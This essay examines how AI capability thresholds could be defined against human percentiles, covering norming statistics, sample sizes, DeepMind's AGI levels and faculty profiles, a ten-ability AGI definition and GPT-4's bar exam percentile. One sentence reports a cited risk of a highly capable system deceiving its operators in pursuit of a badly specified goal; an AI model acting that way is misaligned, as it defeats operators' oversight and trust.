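# Defining AI capability thresholds against the distribution of human ability

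## Percentiles, norms and what a threshold needs

A capability threshold is a level of AI ability that triggers a duty, a safeguard or a pause. Legislators put such thresholds into statutes, and AI companies put them into safety frameworks, their published rules on which capabilities require which safeguards. Drafters need some measure of ability, and comparison with people is an obvious choice because most readers have some sense of what an average adult or a good chemist can do. The simplest such rule would require a developer to do X if its AI system scores above the 90th percentile of people. Psychologists and educational testers have ranked people against one another for about a century, and their methods show how much a drafter would have to specify before anyone could apply this rule.

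### Percentiles and the people behind them

A score's percentile is the percentage of people in a stated group who score below it. If 90 of every 100 adults score below 35 on a test, a score of 35 is at the 90th percentile for adults.

A person's percentile can depend on how ties are counted. *Norms and Standardized Scores*, a set of slides for a university psychology course, contains a table of 52 people's scores. Of these, 42 were below 34, six were exactly 34 and four were higher. Someone with a 34 has beaten 81% of the group. The formula on the slides counts half of the ties as beaten, which gives 87%, and counting all of them gives 92%. A score of 34 would therefore set off a trigger at the 90th percentile only if all ties counted as beaten, and few readers of a statute would think to ask which convention applied. Short tests make this worse, because each extra point moves a person past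 many others. Timmerman, De Bildt and Urban (2025), in *The GRoNC*, a set of guidelines for reporting test scores, suggest that percentiles suit tests with more than about 40 possible scores, and that shorter tests need a warning.

A bigger decision is the choice of reference population, the group of people a percentile is about, such as all adults or all law graduates. The same chemistry score could be at the 99th percentile of adults and the 40th percentile of chemistry teachers. Nobody can test every adult, so test makers estimate how the reference population scores by testing a norming sample, such as 1,500 adults chosen to represent a whole country. The main American reference work on testing is *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, written jointly by associations of educational researchers, psychologists and measurement specialists (AERA, APA and NCME). It requires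 a norming report to specify the population, the sampling procedure, the participation rate, the dates of testing and the precision of the norms.

AI researchers more often speak of a human baseline, meaning people's results on a test that are compared with an AI system's. An example is the scores of twelve graduate students who answer the same 200 questions as a model. These scores give a rough average but cannot locate the 90th percentile of any population. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, found that machine learning researchers had no agreed framework for testing the people they compared with their algorithms.

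### One score, two readings

A norm-referenced score describes where someone ranks among other people, while a criterion-referenced score describes which tasks they can do, regardless of how others perform. Timmerman and colleagues note that one test can support both readings. For example, suppose a hundred-question exam on running a chemical plant safely has a pass mark of 75, which the examiners chose because operators who reach it rarely make dangerous mistakes. On the criterion-referenced reading, a candidate who scores 82 has passed. On the norm-referenced reading, the candidate has beaten 90% of this year's group. If a stronger group sits the exam next year, the same 82 might beat only 70% of them, even though a person who scores 82 can still do the same things in the plant.

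A regulator who worries about harm mostly cares about which tasks a system can do, and percentile rank among humans can be a poor guide to that. Almost no adult can land an airliner, so a system could beat 99% of adults in a flight simulator and still crash every time. Rank can also understate the danger, since a system at the 30th percentile of professional programmers might do a great deal of damage if someone ran ten thousand copies at once.

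Testers sometimes turn a rank into a category. On the Strengths and Difficulties Questionnaire, which screens children for psychological problems, the most extreme 10% of scores usually count as "abnormal" and the next 10% as "borderline". Timmerman and colleagues accept such cut-offs only where outside evidence, such as the known prevalence of a disorder, supports the chosen percentile. Without it, they argue, the category only restates the rank, as the familiar verbal labels for IQ ranges do. They prefer cut-offs based on data showing which scores predict the outcome of interest. Someone drafting an AI threshold will often lack those data, because the outcomes that worry regulators most have never happened. I suspect this is much of the reason human percentiles appeal to drafters.

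### Error, and whether the test works the same way for a machine

Measurement error is the amount by which a score would vary if someone tested the same person or system again. A student who gets 81 on Monday might get 84 on Thursday, and a language model can give two different answers to the same question. A small error in points can move a score many percentiles. In the table of 52 people, a score of 34, give or take one point, covers the range from the 77th percentile to the 92nd.

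Test makers usually report such a margin as an interval around the score. Timmerman and colleagues point out that the usual interval leaves out a second error, which comes from testing only some of the reference population. *Improving confidence intervals for normed test scores* (2018) shows how to calculate that second margin, and in its simulations a norming sample of about 1,000 people gave reasonable precision. The US National Center for Education Statistics (NCES) asks for both errors to be included in the standard errors of group averages. Comparing people with an AI system adds a third source of error, the variation between runs of the system.

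Measurement invariance is the condition that a test measures the same ability in two groups, here people and AI systems. A mathematics test full of long word problems can violate it among people, because it measures mathematics for native speakers but partly measures reading for recent immigrants. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) defines invariance formally as F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y) for every ability level y, where F is the distribution of answers X, ξ is the underlying ability and g is the group. This means that test-takers of equal ability have the same distribution of answers whichever group they belong to. The paper compares an AI system's score on a human test to the reading from a heart rate monitor strapped to a robot arm, where a zero would not indicate death.

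Their worked example is a personality test, where their doubt is easiest to accept. For tests of ability, evidence comes from Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), who gave 21 language models 667 questions from the US medical licensing exam in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*. More than 300 medical students had tried each question. Of the third of questions that students found hardest, 70.4% were each solved by over 90% of the models. The order of difficulty for models barely matched the order for students, with a rank correlation of 0.134 (1 would mean the same order, 0 no relation). On mathematics questions from the SAT, the US college admission test, the correlation was 0.386. The medical figure probably overstates the gap, because three quarters of all the exam questions were solved by nearly all the models, so those questions differed little in difficulty for them. Romero, Martínez-Plumed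 and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* that human and machine errors do correlate once researchers find a good measure of difficulty.

A person who does well on a medical exam can usually also take a history and notice that a patient looks ill, because people tend to acquire those skills together. Without invariance, someone drafting a threshold cannot assume that an AI system with the same score can do these untested tasks.

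### What the drafter has to decide

A percentile trigger leaves at least seven things open, and each can change the verdict.

1. Which people? "All adults" does not settle the country, the language or the upper age limit. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. "Experts" is looser still. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, warn that the word can take in people whose expertise has little to do with the threat.
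2. Which tasks? A system can rank high on written questions and low on month-long projects. Testers also shorten tests for people to save money, and then the two sides have not sat the same test.
3. What tools, and how much time? A chemist with a day and a library is a different opponent from a chemist with ten minutes and a pencil. The drafter also has to decide whether the people may use AI systems themselves. For the machine, *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (2026) cites work showing that incidental demands of a task can mask what a model is able to do.
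4. What reason do the people have to try? Suppose a fifth of a paid sample clicks at random. A system that beats half of the people who made an effort will then appear at about the 60th percentile. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to report how they motivated participants, because an artificially low baseline can make a model look more dangerous than it is.
5. How do domains combine? Aggregation is the rule that turns scores from several tasks or domains into one verdict, for example "above the 90th percentile in at least three of five subjects".
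6. How much error is tolerable, and in which direction? A rule can fire once the evidence shows that a system is above the line, or it can fire unless the evidence shows that the system is below it.
7. When do the norms expire? Measured intelligence has risen from one generation to the next, a drift that also troubles IQ cut-offs in US death-penalty law. Systems for reviewing test quality treat norms as outdated after 8 or 20 years, according to Timmerman and colleagues. If people change their habits of work because of AI, 8 years may be too generous.

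The way scores are aggregated can decide the outcome without anyone noticing. Sühr and colleagues take the example of MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions for language models, which has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. A model that gets 90% in law and 50% in chemistry averages 84% over the pooled questions. A model with those two scores reversed averages 56%. If each subject counted equally, both models would get 70%.

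Converting scores to percentiles before averaging them does not help. *Norms and Standardized Scores* warns that averaging percentile ranks is not meaningful, because equal steps in rank are not equal steps in ability. Suppose a system is at the 50th percentile in one domain and the 99th in another, and that human scores in both follow a bell curve. The average of the two percentiles is 74.5. Averaging the standardized scores instead, and ranking the result among people's own averages, puts the system at about the 88th percentile if the two skills are perfectly correlated in people, and at about the 95th if they are unrelated. The system would meet a threshold that requires the 90th percentile in any one domain, but not one that requires it in every domain.

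### How many people a high percentile takes

Suppose the drafter has settled all this, and testers can draw people at random from the reference population. If they test n people and the system beats a share p of them, the standard error of that share is √(p(1−p)/n). This measures how far the share would typically fall from the true figure by chance. If the system beats 90 of 100 people, the standard error is 0.03, or three percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends about twice that on either side, so it runs from the 84th to the 96th percentile. Results close to the threshold require larger samples. If a system beats 92% of a sample, the sample must have about 500 people to show with 95% confidence that the system is above the 90th percentile.

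The formula fails when the system outscores everyone in the sample, because p is then 1 and the standard error is zero, even for a sample of three people. A direct calculation works better. Suppose the system is exactly at the 90th percentile. The chance that one randomly chosen person scores below it is 0.9, and the chance that n people all do is 0.9ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the system is above the 90th percentile, testers need that chance to be at most 5%. This takes 29 people, who give a chance of 4.7%, while 28 give 5.2%. For the 99th percentile, the same calculation with 0.99ⁿ gives 299 people. If one person outscores the system, the required sample grows by more than half.

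| Percentile to establish with 95% confidence | People needed if the system beats them all | People needed if one person beats the system |
|---|---|---|
| 90th | 29 | 46 |
| 95th | 59 | 93 |
| 99th | 299 | 473 |

These numbers are minimums, and they protect only against false alarms. A system that is truly at the 95th percentile has a 23% chance of beating all of 29 random people. A rule that requires beating all 29 would therefore miss that system about three times in four, so the rule should specify whether it is meant to limit false alarms or misses.

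Norming a test is harder because it requires finding the score that marks each percentile. *Design and other methodological considerations*, a 2018 paper on growth charts for babies, explains that extreme percentiles are imprecise because so few observations lie there. Out of 400 people, only about four are above the 99th percentile, and those four largely determine the estimate of that percentile. If scores follow a bell curve with the spread of an IQ test, a sample of 400 gives a standard error of about 0.9 points for the median, 1.3 for the 90th percentile and 2.8 for the 99th. Timmerman and colleagues cite 400 people per reference population as good for important decisions. By that standard, a drafter who wants separate norms for five professions would need 2,000 people.

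### Convenience samples and the top of the scale

This multiplication assumes random draws, which testers almost never get. There may be no list of the population, privacy law may prevent testers from using one that exists, and many of the people they invite will refuse. AI researchers often settle for a convenience sample, made up of people who are easy to reach, such as colleagues, students or workers on an online platform. Suppose a system is at the 80th percentile of adults, but 98% of the people on the platform would score below it. It has a 56% chance of beating 29 of them in a row, in which case the testers would wrongly report, with a nominal error rate of 5%, that it is above the 90th percentile of adults. Recruiting more people from the same platform would only give a more precise estimate of how the system ranks on that platform. A pool of unusually able volunteers causes the opposite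 error, making a dangerous system look ordinary.

Test makers usually respond with quotas, filling the sample until its mix of ages, education levels and regions matches the census. Quotas correct only for the traits they cover, so people who enjoy tests, for example, may still be overrepresented compared with people who avoid them.

Romero and colleagues tested a newer correction. They gave language models a description of one subgroup and its success rate on a question, then asked for the success rate of the full sample, which the researchers already knew. The estimates were off by an average of only 3 to 4 percentage points on a set of short reasoning puzzles, but by 12 to 16 points on TIMSS, an international school test of mathematics and science. On TIMSS, the estimates had a correlation of roughly 0.5 to 0.7 with the true rates, compared with about 0.83 for the raw subgroup rates. The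 correction is a weak basis for a legal trigger because it can make the match with the true rates worse.

Even with a perfect sample, the percentile stops rising once a system beats everyone in it, so a later system that is ten times faster or solves problems no person can solve gets the same result. A larger sample raises this limit a little. Beating all of 2,995 people would establish the 99.9th percentile, but some professions have fewer members than that. Romero and colleagues replace percentiles with a logarithmic scale, on which each step up reduces the number of people who succeed by the same factor. This distinguishes levels within the top 1%, but the scale also has no value for a task at which nobody succeeds. McCaslin and colleagues allow developers to leave out a human baseline where weaker models have already far outscored experts, because they consider the comparison no longer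 informative. A rule for systems that outperform everyone needs a measure that can still distinguish between them.

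## Google DeepMind's percentile levels and ten-ability profiles

In 2023 Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, published a scale of AI ability whose upper levels are defined by human percentiles. Its researchers wanted to clarify the debate about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for an AI system at least as capable as a person at most tasks. In *Position*, the conference version of a paper usually known as "Levels of AGI", Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2024) reviewed nine existing definitions and proposed a series of levels to replace the single threshold.

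### The ladder

Google DeepMind's scale has five levels of performance above a base level for software without any AI. Each level has a narrow version, for systems that do one clearly defined set of tasks, and a general version.

| Level | Standard | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
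| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Voice assistants such as Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | The image generator DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | The Go program AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than 100% of humans | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | None |

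The first version called Level 4 "Virtuoso". A general system qualifies for a level by reaching it on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. A Competent AGI would do at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, and could be Superhuman at a few. In 2023 the best chatbots wrote short essays at the Competent level but did mathematics and most other tasks at the Emerging level, so their overall level was Emerging.

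Morris and colleagues never argue directly for percentiles over other scales. They argue that a definition should concern what a system can do and not how it does it, that it should separate depth of skill from breadth, and that it should mark steps along a path, as the standard levels of driving automation do for cars. Percentiles suit those aims because raw scores in chess and essay writing can't be compared, but a rank among people puts both on one scale. As with any norm-referenced score, though, a reader can't tell from "90th percentile" which essays the system can write.

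"Levels of AGI" attaches no duties to any level, but it is meant to give policymakers clear criteria, and it outlines which risks might arise at which levels. According to the paper, harm below the Expert level would come mostly from people who misuse a system or rely on it carelessly. An Expert AGI would make fewer mistakes but might displace workers across whole industries. Extreme risks, such as a system that deceives its operators in pursuit of a badly specified goal, would mostly appear at the top two levels. The paper calls for developers to publish each model's mixture of levels, and it suggests that an AGI test include items matched to the danger levels in the safety framework of the AI company Anthropic.

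They also saw two reasons why an overall level is a poor guide to risk. First, the order in which a system acquires its skills matters, since strong chemical engineering without strong ethical reasoning "may be a dangerous combination". Second, the same model can serve as a tool that a person fully controls or as an agent that acts alone, so they gave autonomy a separate six-step scale. A law based only on performance levels would treat these two uses the same way.

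### "Skilled adults" and "most tasks"

For every level from Competent to Exceptional, the reference population is adults "who possess the relevant skill". The paper's only example is English writing, where the comparison group is everyone literate and fluent in English. This standard is lenient, since a writer at the 90th percentile of that group might never have sold any work. In surgery the comparison group would presumably be surgeons. In chess it is unclear, because "possessing the skill" might mean knowing the rules or playing in tournaments.

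The choice of comparison group can shift a system's rating by more than a level. Suppose that 5% of adults can program and that all of them outscore everyone who cannot. A system that matches the median programmer is Competent when compared with programmers, but it is at the 97.5th percentile of all adults, well into the Expert range. Morris and colleagues switch between the two readings. They rate DALL-E 2 as Expert because it makes better images than most people can draw, which compares it with people in general. Comparing it with adults who can draw might have produced a lower rating.

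"Most tasks" is even vaguer. The paper criticizes an earlier definition of AGI for leaving open "what tasks?" and "which people?", but it doesn't answer the first question or propose a test. The researchers expect the required share of tasks to be "a very high percentage", though probably below 100%, yet they also write that a system that passes "the majority" of a future test can count as general for practical purposes. A system that performs at the Expert level on 70 tasks out of 100 would meet the second description but not the first. The researchers also want testers to keep adding tasks, which makes sense for research, but if a statute used such a test, a system could gain or lose a level without changing.

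### The 2026 framework

In March 2026 a DeepMind team that included three of the ladder's creators filled some of these gaps with *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, which divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and self-restraint. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of these. The researchers hypothesize that a system with a serious weakness in any faculty will fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do. They acknowledge that the link between each faculty and practical performance still needs evidence.

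The protocol has three stages. In the first, testers give the system several tasks for each faculty, varying in format and difficulty and including some that are easy for people but hard for machines. The tasks should be held out, so that developers cannot have seen them or trained on them, and an independent party should audit both the tasks and the results.

Next, a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education does the same tasks, with the same instructions, answer format and tools. Their results form the human baseline. The researchers exclude people with less schooling because real-world work draws on knowledge that people usually gain through formal education.

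Finally, testers give every person and the system one score per faculty, and plot the share of people whom the system beats. The score might be a simple average over tasks, or it might come from item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers while accounting for each question's difficulty. The result is a profile of ten percentiles, such as the 97th in perception and the 30th in attention, and the framework does not add them up.

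This baseline differs from the ladder's "skilled adults", so the same percentile means something different in each. Suppose that on a test of numerical reasoning the 2026 baseline averages 100 points and accountants average 120, and that both groups' scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15. The 90th percentile of the baseline is 119 points, which is only the 48th percentile among accountants. If accountants were the skilled adults, a system scoring 119 would narrowly miss Competent on the 2023 ladder. The 90th percentile of accountants is 139 points, which about one person in 200 from the baseline exceeds. For skills that nearly everyone has, such as recognizing a friend's voice, the two groups are nearly the same. A regulator who writes "90th percentile, as defined by Google DeepMind" would therefore need to specify which paper's definition applies.

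### Caveats and missing data

The framework's strongest example profile is a system at the 99th percentile on all ten faculties. The researchers considered a stricter test, outperforming the best person in the sample on every faculty, and noted that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. A single exceptional participant can raise that maximum. The researchers added that even a system at the 99th percentile would need further scrutiny, because no practical sample captures the full range of human ability.

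The researchers recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, because developers often do not disclose a system's components and nobody will use the model without its tools. If the system can search the web, however, a test of historical knowledge becomes a test of web search. The researchers require at least that people get the same tools, which is fair but changes what the test measures for both people and AI.

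They list three main sources of uncertainty: the quality of the tasks, whether the tasks isolate the intended faculty, and the randomness of AI systems. The list omits sampling error in the human baseline, although every percentile in a profile depends on that baseline.

The three profiles in the paper belong to hypothetical systems. As of early December 2026, DeepMind does not appear to have published human results for the ten faculties, so nobody can yet use the framework to assign a real system a percentile. The post that launched *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* announced a $200,000 competition on Kaggle, Google's platform for data-science contests, to build tests for the five faculties with the largest gaps: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. In November DeepMind released a benchmark called Humanity's First Exam. Rojas (2026) reported in *Google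 DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that its 544 prompts check whether models answer simple everyday questions correctly every time. The resulting score measures reliability and does not show how a model compares with people.

### Adding up ten abilities

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), a group from more than two dozen institutions, had already published scores for real systems in *A Definition of AGI*. They define AGI as a system that at least equals a well-educated adult in the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. Their list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which psychologists built from a century of data on how people's test scores correlate. The theory groups dozens of narrow skills under a smaller number of broad abilities, with general intelligence at the top. The researchers adapt ten broad abilities, weight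 each at 10%, and count a total score of 100% as AGI.

They scored two models from OpenAI, GPT-4 of 2023 and GPT-5 of 2025.

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
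| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

AI researchers call such a profile "jagged". GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories, a combination that would suggest brain damage in a person. Both models are now well out of date, but Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two on their website in August 2026. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still took its model scores from the original table.

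Few of the points depend on a percentile. A model earns both points for arithmetic by exceeding 95% on a set of school word problems, and both points for deduction by reaching 86% on a logic test, which the paper calls human-level. For science, it needs the top mark on Advanced Placement exams in two of three subjects. American secondary school students take these exams for college credit. The paper notes that the top mark often corresponds to the 80th percentile of test-takers or better, so the model is being compared with strong students who chose to study the subject.

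The clearest exception is a set of visual pattern puzzles, Raven's Progressive Matrices, worth four of the hundred points. A model gets no points below the human median, two from the median up to the 90th percentile, and all four at the 90th percentile or above. The testers calculate this percentile by averaging the model's percentiles on two versions of the puzzles, even though an average of ranks has no clear meaning.

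*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, rates the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues highly for having a precise reference population "benchmarked against population norms". The scoring rules don't seem to support that praise, since most are fixed pass marks. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that 100% represents a "highly proficient" individual who has mastered every tested area, and that a college degree would not be enough. They report no results from people who took the whole battery, so we don't know what share of well-educated adults would count as generally intelligent under the definition. DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* cites the definition as an example of work without robust human comparisons. The criticism is fair, though DeepMind has not yet supplied such comparisons either.

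### What critics dispute

The most common objection is to adding up the scores. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, points out that a sum lets very high scores in one ability make up for total failure in another. He replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages, (mean of sᵖ)^(1/p), where s is the score on each ability. At p = 1 this is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores reduce the result more. It becomes the geometric mean at p = 0 and the harmonic mean at p = −1. Averaged over all values of p from −1 to 1, GPT-5 gets 24% and GPT-4 gets 7%.

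Fourati notes that 24% is close to GPT-5's results on a difficult reasoning test, where two versions of the model scored 18% and 10%. The agreement is weak evidence, because percentages on unrelated scales can match by chance. His number also depends on how he handles zeros. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, and GPT-5 has one, so he replaces zeros with a tiny positive value. Using one percentage point instead would raise GPT-5's 24% to about 36%. Testers cannot confidently distinguish a memory score of zero from a score of 1%, so a legal threshold should not depend on the difference.

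Hendrycks and colleagues had conceded much of the general point in the original paper. They warn that a system with a total of 90% and no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend reporting the profile alongside the total. They also compare a mind to an engine whose weakest part limits its power, which fits poorly with a score that adds the parts together.

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights. He argues that a slow system can still learn over time, while one that retains nothing cannot build on experience, so the two defects should not lower the score equally. He suggests basing the weights partly on how strongly each ability correlates with general intelligence in people. Reasoning gets 14%, mathematics and knowledge 13% each, and speed 6%. Long-term memory storage gets 7%, less than under equal weights, even though its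 absence was his leading example. His weights raise GPT-5's score from 57% to 64%, despite its lack of long-term memory storage. He calls the weights illustrative and wants testers to publish a range of results.

Reynolds does not overcome one argument for equal weights. In people, on-the-spot reasoning predicts performance on many other tests, but Hendrycks and colleagues write that this may not hold for AI systems. They weighted every ability at 10% because they did not know which abilities matter most in a machine. Weights derived from human correlations assume that the same pattern holds in AI systems, and the evidence on exam difficulty in the previous section gives reason to doubt that.

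Reynolds also objects to testing a system only once. He asks which score should count if a model scores 70% on reasoning today and 30% on similar problems tomorrow in a fresh session. The definition partly addresses this by requiring long-term memory tests to take place in a new session, in some cases after 48 hours or a week of other activity, but its other tests have no such requirement. Reynolds proposes correlating a system's ten scores before and after a disturbance, such as a delay. This would miss a uniform drop, since the correlation stays perfect if every score halves. He pairs it with separate measures of lasting learning and error correction.

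The forum post *a bad definition of agi* (October 2025) challenges the definition's boundary between a system and its tools. The definition treats web search and external databases as workarounds that hide a poor memory, so it turns them off in the memory tests. The post asks why the written reasoning that a model produces before answering is not also a workaround, since it uses a strength in language to make up for a weakness in logic. The paper argues that workarounds are inefficient and break down on tasks that take days or weeks. That is a reasonable claim about the memory aids of 2025, but it gives no general rule for telling an ability from an aid. DeepMind's 2026 framework instead tests the system with its built-in tools, so a model that keeps notes in a database could beat most people on memory there and score zero under the paper's definition.

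### How rare it is to be above average at everything

The share of people who would meet a threshold such as "above the human median on all ten abilities" depends on how strongly the abilities are correlated. If they are independent, a person has a one-in-two chance of exceeding the median on each, so the chance of exceeding it on all ten is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. If they are perfectly correlated, half of all people meet the threshold.

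Real people's abilities are neither unrelated nor perfectly correlated. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* reports that people who do well on one set of cognitive questions tend to do well on others, although many cognitive scientists dispute that a single general ability is the cause. If scores are jointly normal (each follows a bell curve, and so does any weighted sum of them) and every pair of abilities has a correlation of 0.5, exactly 1 in 11 people would score above the median on all ten abilities.

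The proof gives each person eleven independent random numbers from the same bell curve. One number is the handicap, and each of the ten abilities is a different one of the remaining numbers minus the handicap. The handicap contributes half of each ability's variance, so any two abilities correlate at 0.5. Each ability has a median of zero, so a person is above the median on all ten exactly when the handicap is the smallest of the eleven numbers. Each number is equally likely to be the smallest, so the probability is 1 in 11.

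Higher thresholds magnify the effect of correlation.

| Threshold on all ten abilities | Independent | Every pair correlates at 0.5 | Perfectly correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the 50th percentile | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 11 | 1 in 2 |
| Above the 90th percentile | 1 in 10 billion | About 1 in 620 | 1 in 10 |
| Above the 99th percentile | 1 in 10²⁰ | About 1 in 106,000 | 1 in 100 |

The figure of 0.5 is only an illustration, because nobody has measured how DeepMind's ten faculties correlate in its proposed baseline. We therefore don't know whether people at "the 90th percentile on every faculty" are common enough to be found in every large office building or so rare that none are alive.

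*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* says that a system above the median on every faculty can match "at least 50% of the human sample". This is loosely worded, because it is true of each faculty separately but not necessarily of all ten together. Suppose a system is exactly at the median on all ten, and the correlations between faculties are 0.5. By the same arithmetic, out of every 11 people, the system beats one on everything, one beats it on everything, and the other nine are each better than it at something. An employer who replaced a random half of the workforce with this system would lose a good deal of ability.

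A rule that requires "most" abilities is far easier to meet. In the example with the handicap, a person's number of above-median abilities is equally likely to be anything from zero to ten, so 5 people in 11 are above the median on at least six abilities, and 2 in 11 on at least nine. Requiring the 90th percentile on at least one ability, or "Expert in at least one domain", is also less strict than it sounds. About 40% of people would meet that requirement if the correlations between abilities were 0.5, and 65% would if the abilities were independent.

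### Three rules and one uneven profile

GPT-5's scores show how the aggregation rule can determine whether a system reaches a capability trigger. Suppose the trigger is set at 5 points out of 10. These are checklist points, not percentiles, but the same logic applies. For comparison, an imaginary system scores 5.5 on every ability.

| Rule | GPT-5 | Even system |
|---|---|---|
| Average of at least 5 | 5.7, triggers | 5.5, triggers |
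| Lowest score of at least 5 | 0, does not trigger | 5.5, triggers |
| At least six of ten abilities at 5 or more | Five, does not trigger | Ten, triggers |

GPT-5 has the higher average but triggers only one of the three rules. One more point for working memory would also change its result under the majority rule, by giving it a sixth ability at 5. Hendrycks and colleagues award such a point for remembering a collection of voices and sounds, a test GPT-5 failed. Few legislators would want a safety duty to depend on that test.

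The minimum rule best fits the idea of general intelligence, but it has practical problems. If a system is truly above the line on all ten abilities, and each test has an independent 5% chance of wrongly placing it below, there is a 40% chance that at least one test will do so. A developer could also avoid the trigger by leaving just one ability weak.

Uneven profiles may persist for some time. In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault and Griffiths (2026) propose that AI progress is fast where training data and tests are plentiful and slow where behaviour reveals little about the underlying mental process. If they are right, a minimum rule mostly tracks the ability with the poorest data, which may have little to do with danger. Hendrycks and colleagues define "Pandemic AI", a system able to engineer and produce new pathogens that could cause a pandemic, as a separate category that could arrive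 before or after AGI. A rule aimed at that risk has to test the relevant skills directly, whatever the system's score in music or speed.

A minimum rule can also give very little warning before a large jump in a system's official level. A system at the 95th percentile on nine abilities and the 5th on memory is officially at the 5th percentile, and it stays there while the other nine improve. If the developer then raises memory to the 95th percentile in a single release, the official level jumps to the 95th too.

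## GPT-4's bar exam percentile

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, its *GPT-4 Technical Report* put the model's score on a simulated bar exam around the top 10% of test-takers. Most American law graduates must pass the bar exam before they can practise. Newspapers and law professors widely repeated the top-10% figure. Within three months Eric Martínez, a doctoral student at MIT, had traced where the figure came from and argued that it was much too high.

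### How the exam produces a score

Many US states use the Uniform Bar Exam, which takes twelve hours over two days and is scored out of 400 points. Half the points come from 200 multiple-choice questions, 120 from six half-hour essays, and 80 from two performance tests. In each performance test, candidates get a file of facts and a small library of legal materials, and have 90 minutes to write something like a legal memo. Only the total score counts, with no minimum for any part, so strong multiple-choice answers can make up for weak essays. Each state sets its own pass mark, from 260 to 273, and 270 is the most common.

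Examiners use a chart to convert the number of correct multiple-choice answers to a 200-point scale. They then adjust the essay marks so that, across all candidates, the written half has about the same average and spread as the multiple-choice half. A candidate's essay score therefore depends on how well everyone else wrote. For example, a group's multiple-choice scores might average 144 with a standard deviation of 18, while its essay marks, out of 6, have a standard deviation of 0.5. A candidate who averages 4.2 on the essays gets about 158 points if the group averages 3.8, but only about 137 if the group averages 4.4.

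GPT-4 did not take the bar exam as part of a group of examinees. Casetext, a legal AI company, and CodeX, a legal technology centre at Stanford, ran the exam for OpenAI, and four of the people involved described it in *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, 2024). They report that the model answered 75.7% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, which converts to 157 points. They gave its written answers an average of 4.2 out of 6 and awarded 140 points for them. They appear to have converted the average proportionally, since 4.2 is 70% of 6 and 140 is 70% of 200. The total was 297, or 298 in OpenAI's version.

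### Where the 90th percentile came from

OpenAI cited sources for its percentiles on other exams, such as the SAT, but none of them covers the bar exam. The National Conference of Bar Examiners, which writes the exam, does not publish percentiles for it. The only indication of a method is a footnote in the March 2023 draft of *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam*, which refers to "a percentile chart from a recent exam administration" without naming it. Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023) identified the benchmark as the February 2019 exam in Illinois. Illinois had its own, similar exam at the time and published percentile charts for it. On the February chart, the 90th percentile is 300 points, two or three points above GPT-4's score.

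February scores are a problematic basis for comparison because most February candidates have already failed in July, as *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) explains. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates were repeating the exam. The median score was about 264 on the February 2019 chart, compared with 282 on a July chart. On the July chart, GPT-4's score falls at about the 68th percentile.

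July candidates also include repeaters, who make up about 23% nationally and score 16 points lower than first-timers on the multiple-choice half. Nobody publishes the distribution for first-timers alone, so Martínez estimated it. He assumed a bell curve and doubled the first-timers' multiple-choice average of 143.8 to get a mean of 287.6 for the whole exam. He calculated the standard deviation as σ = (x − μ)/z, where x is New York's pass mark, μ is the mean and z is the position on a standard bell curve that matches the share of people who failed. His results imply a standard deviation of about 35 points. GPT-4's score of 298 is therefore 0.3 standard deviations above the mean, at the 62nd percentile. This estimate is rougher than a reading from the Illinois charts because it combines a national average with one state's pass rate.

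Finally, Martínez compared GPT-4 only with people who passed. Under his curve, 31% of first-timers score below the passing score of 270, and 62% score below GPT-4. Of the 69% who pass, the share below GPT-4 is therefore (62 − 31)/69, or 45%. His table matches this figure, but his abstract gives the 48th percentile.

| Comparison group | Whole exam (298 points) | Multiple choice (158) | Written half (140) | Total needed for the 90th percentile |
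|---|---|---|---|---|
| February takers in Illinois | 90th | 95th | 69th | 300 |
| July takers in Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th | 320 |
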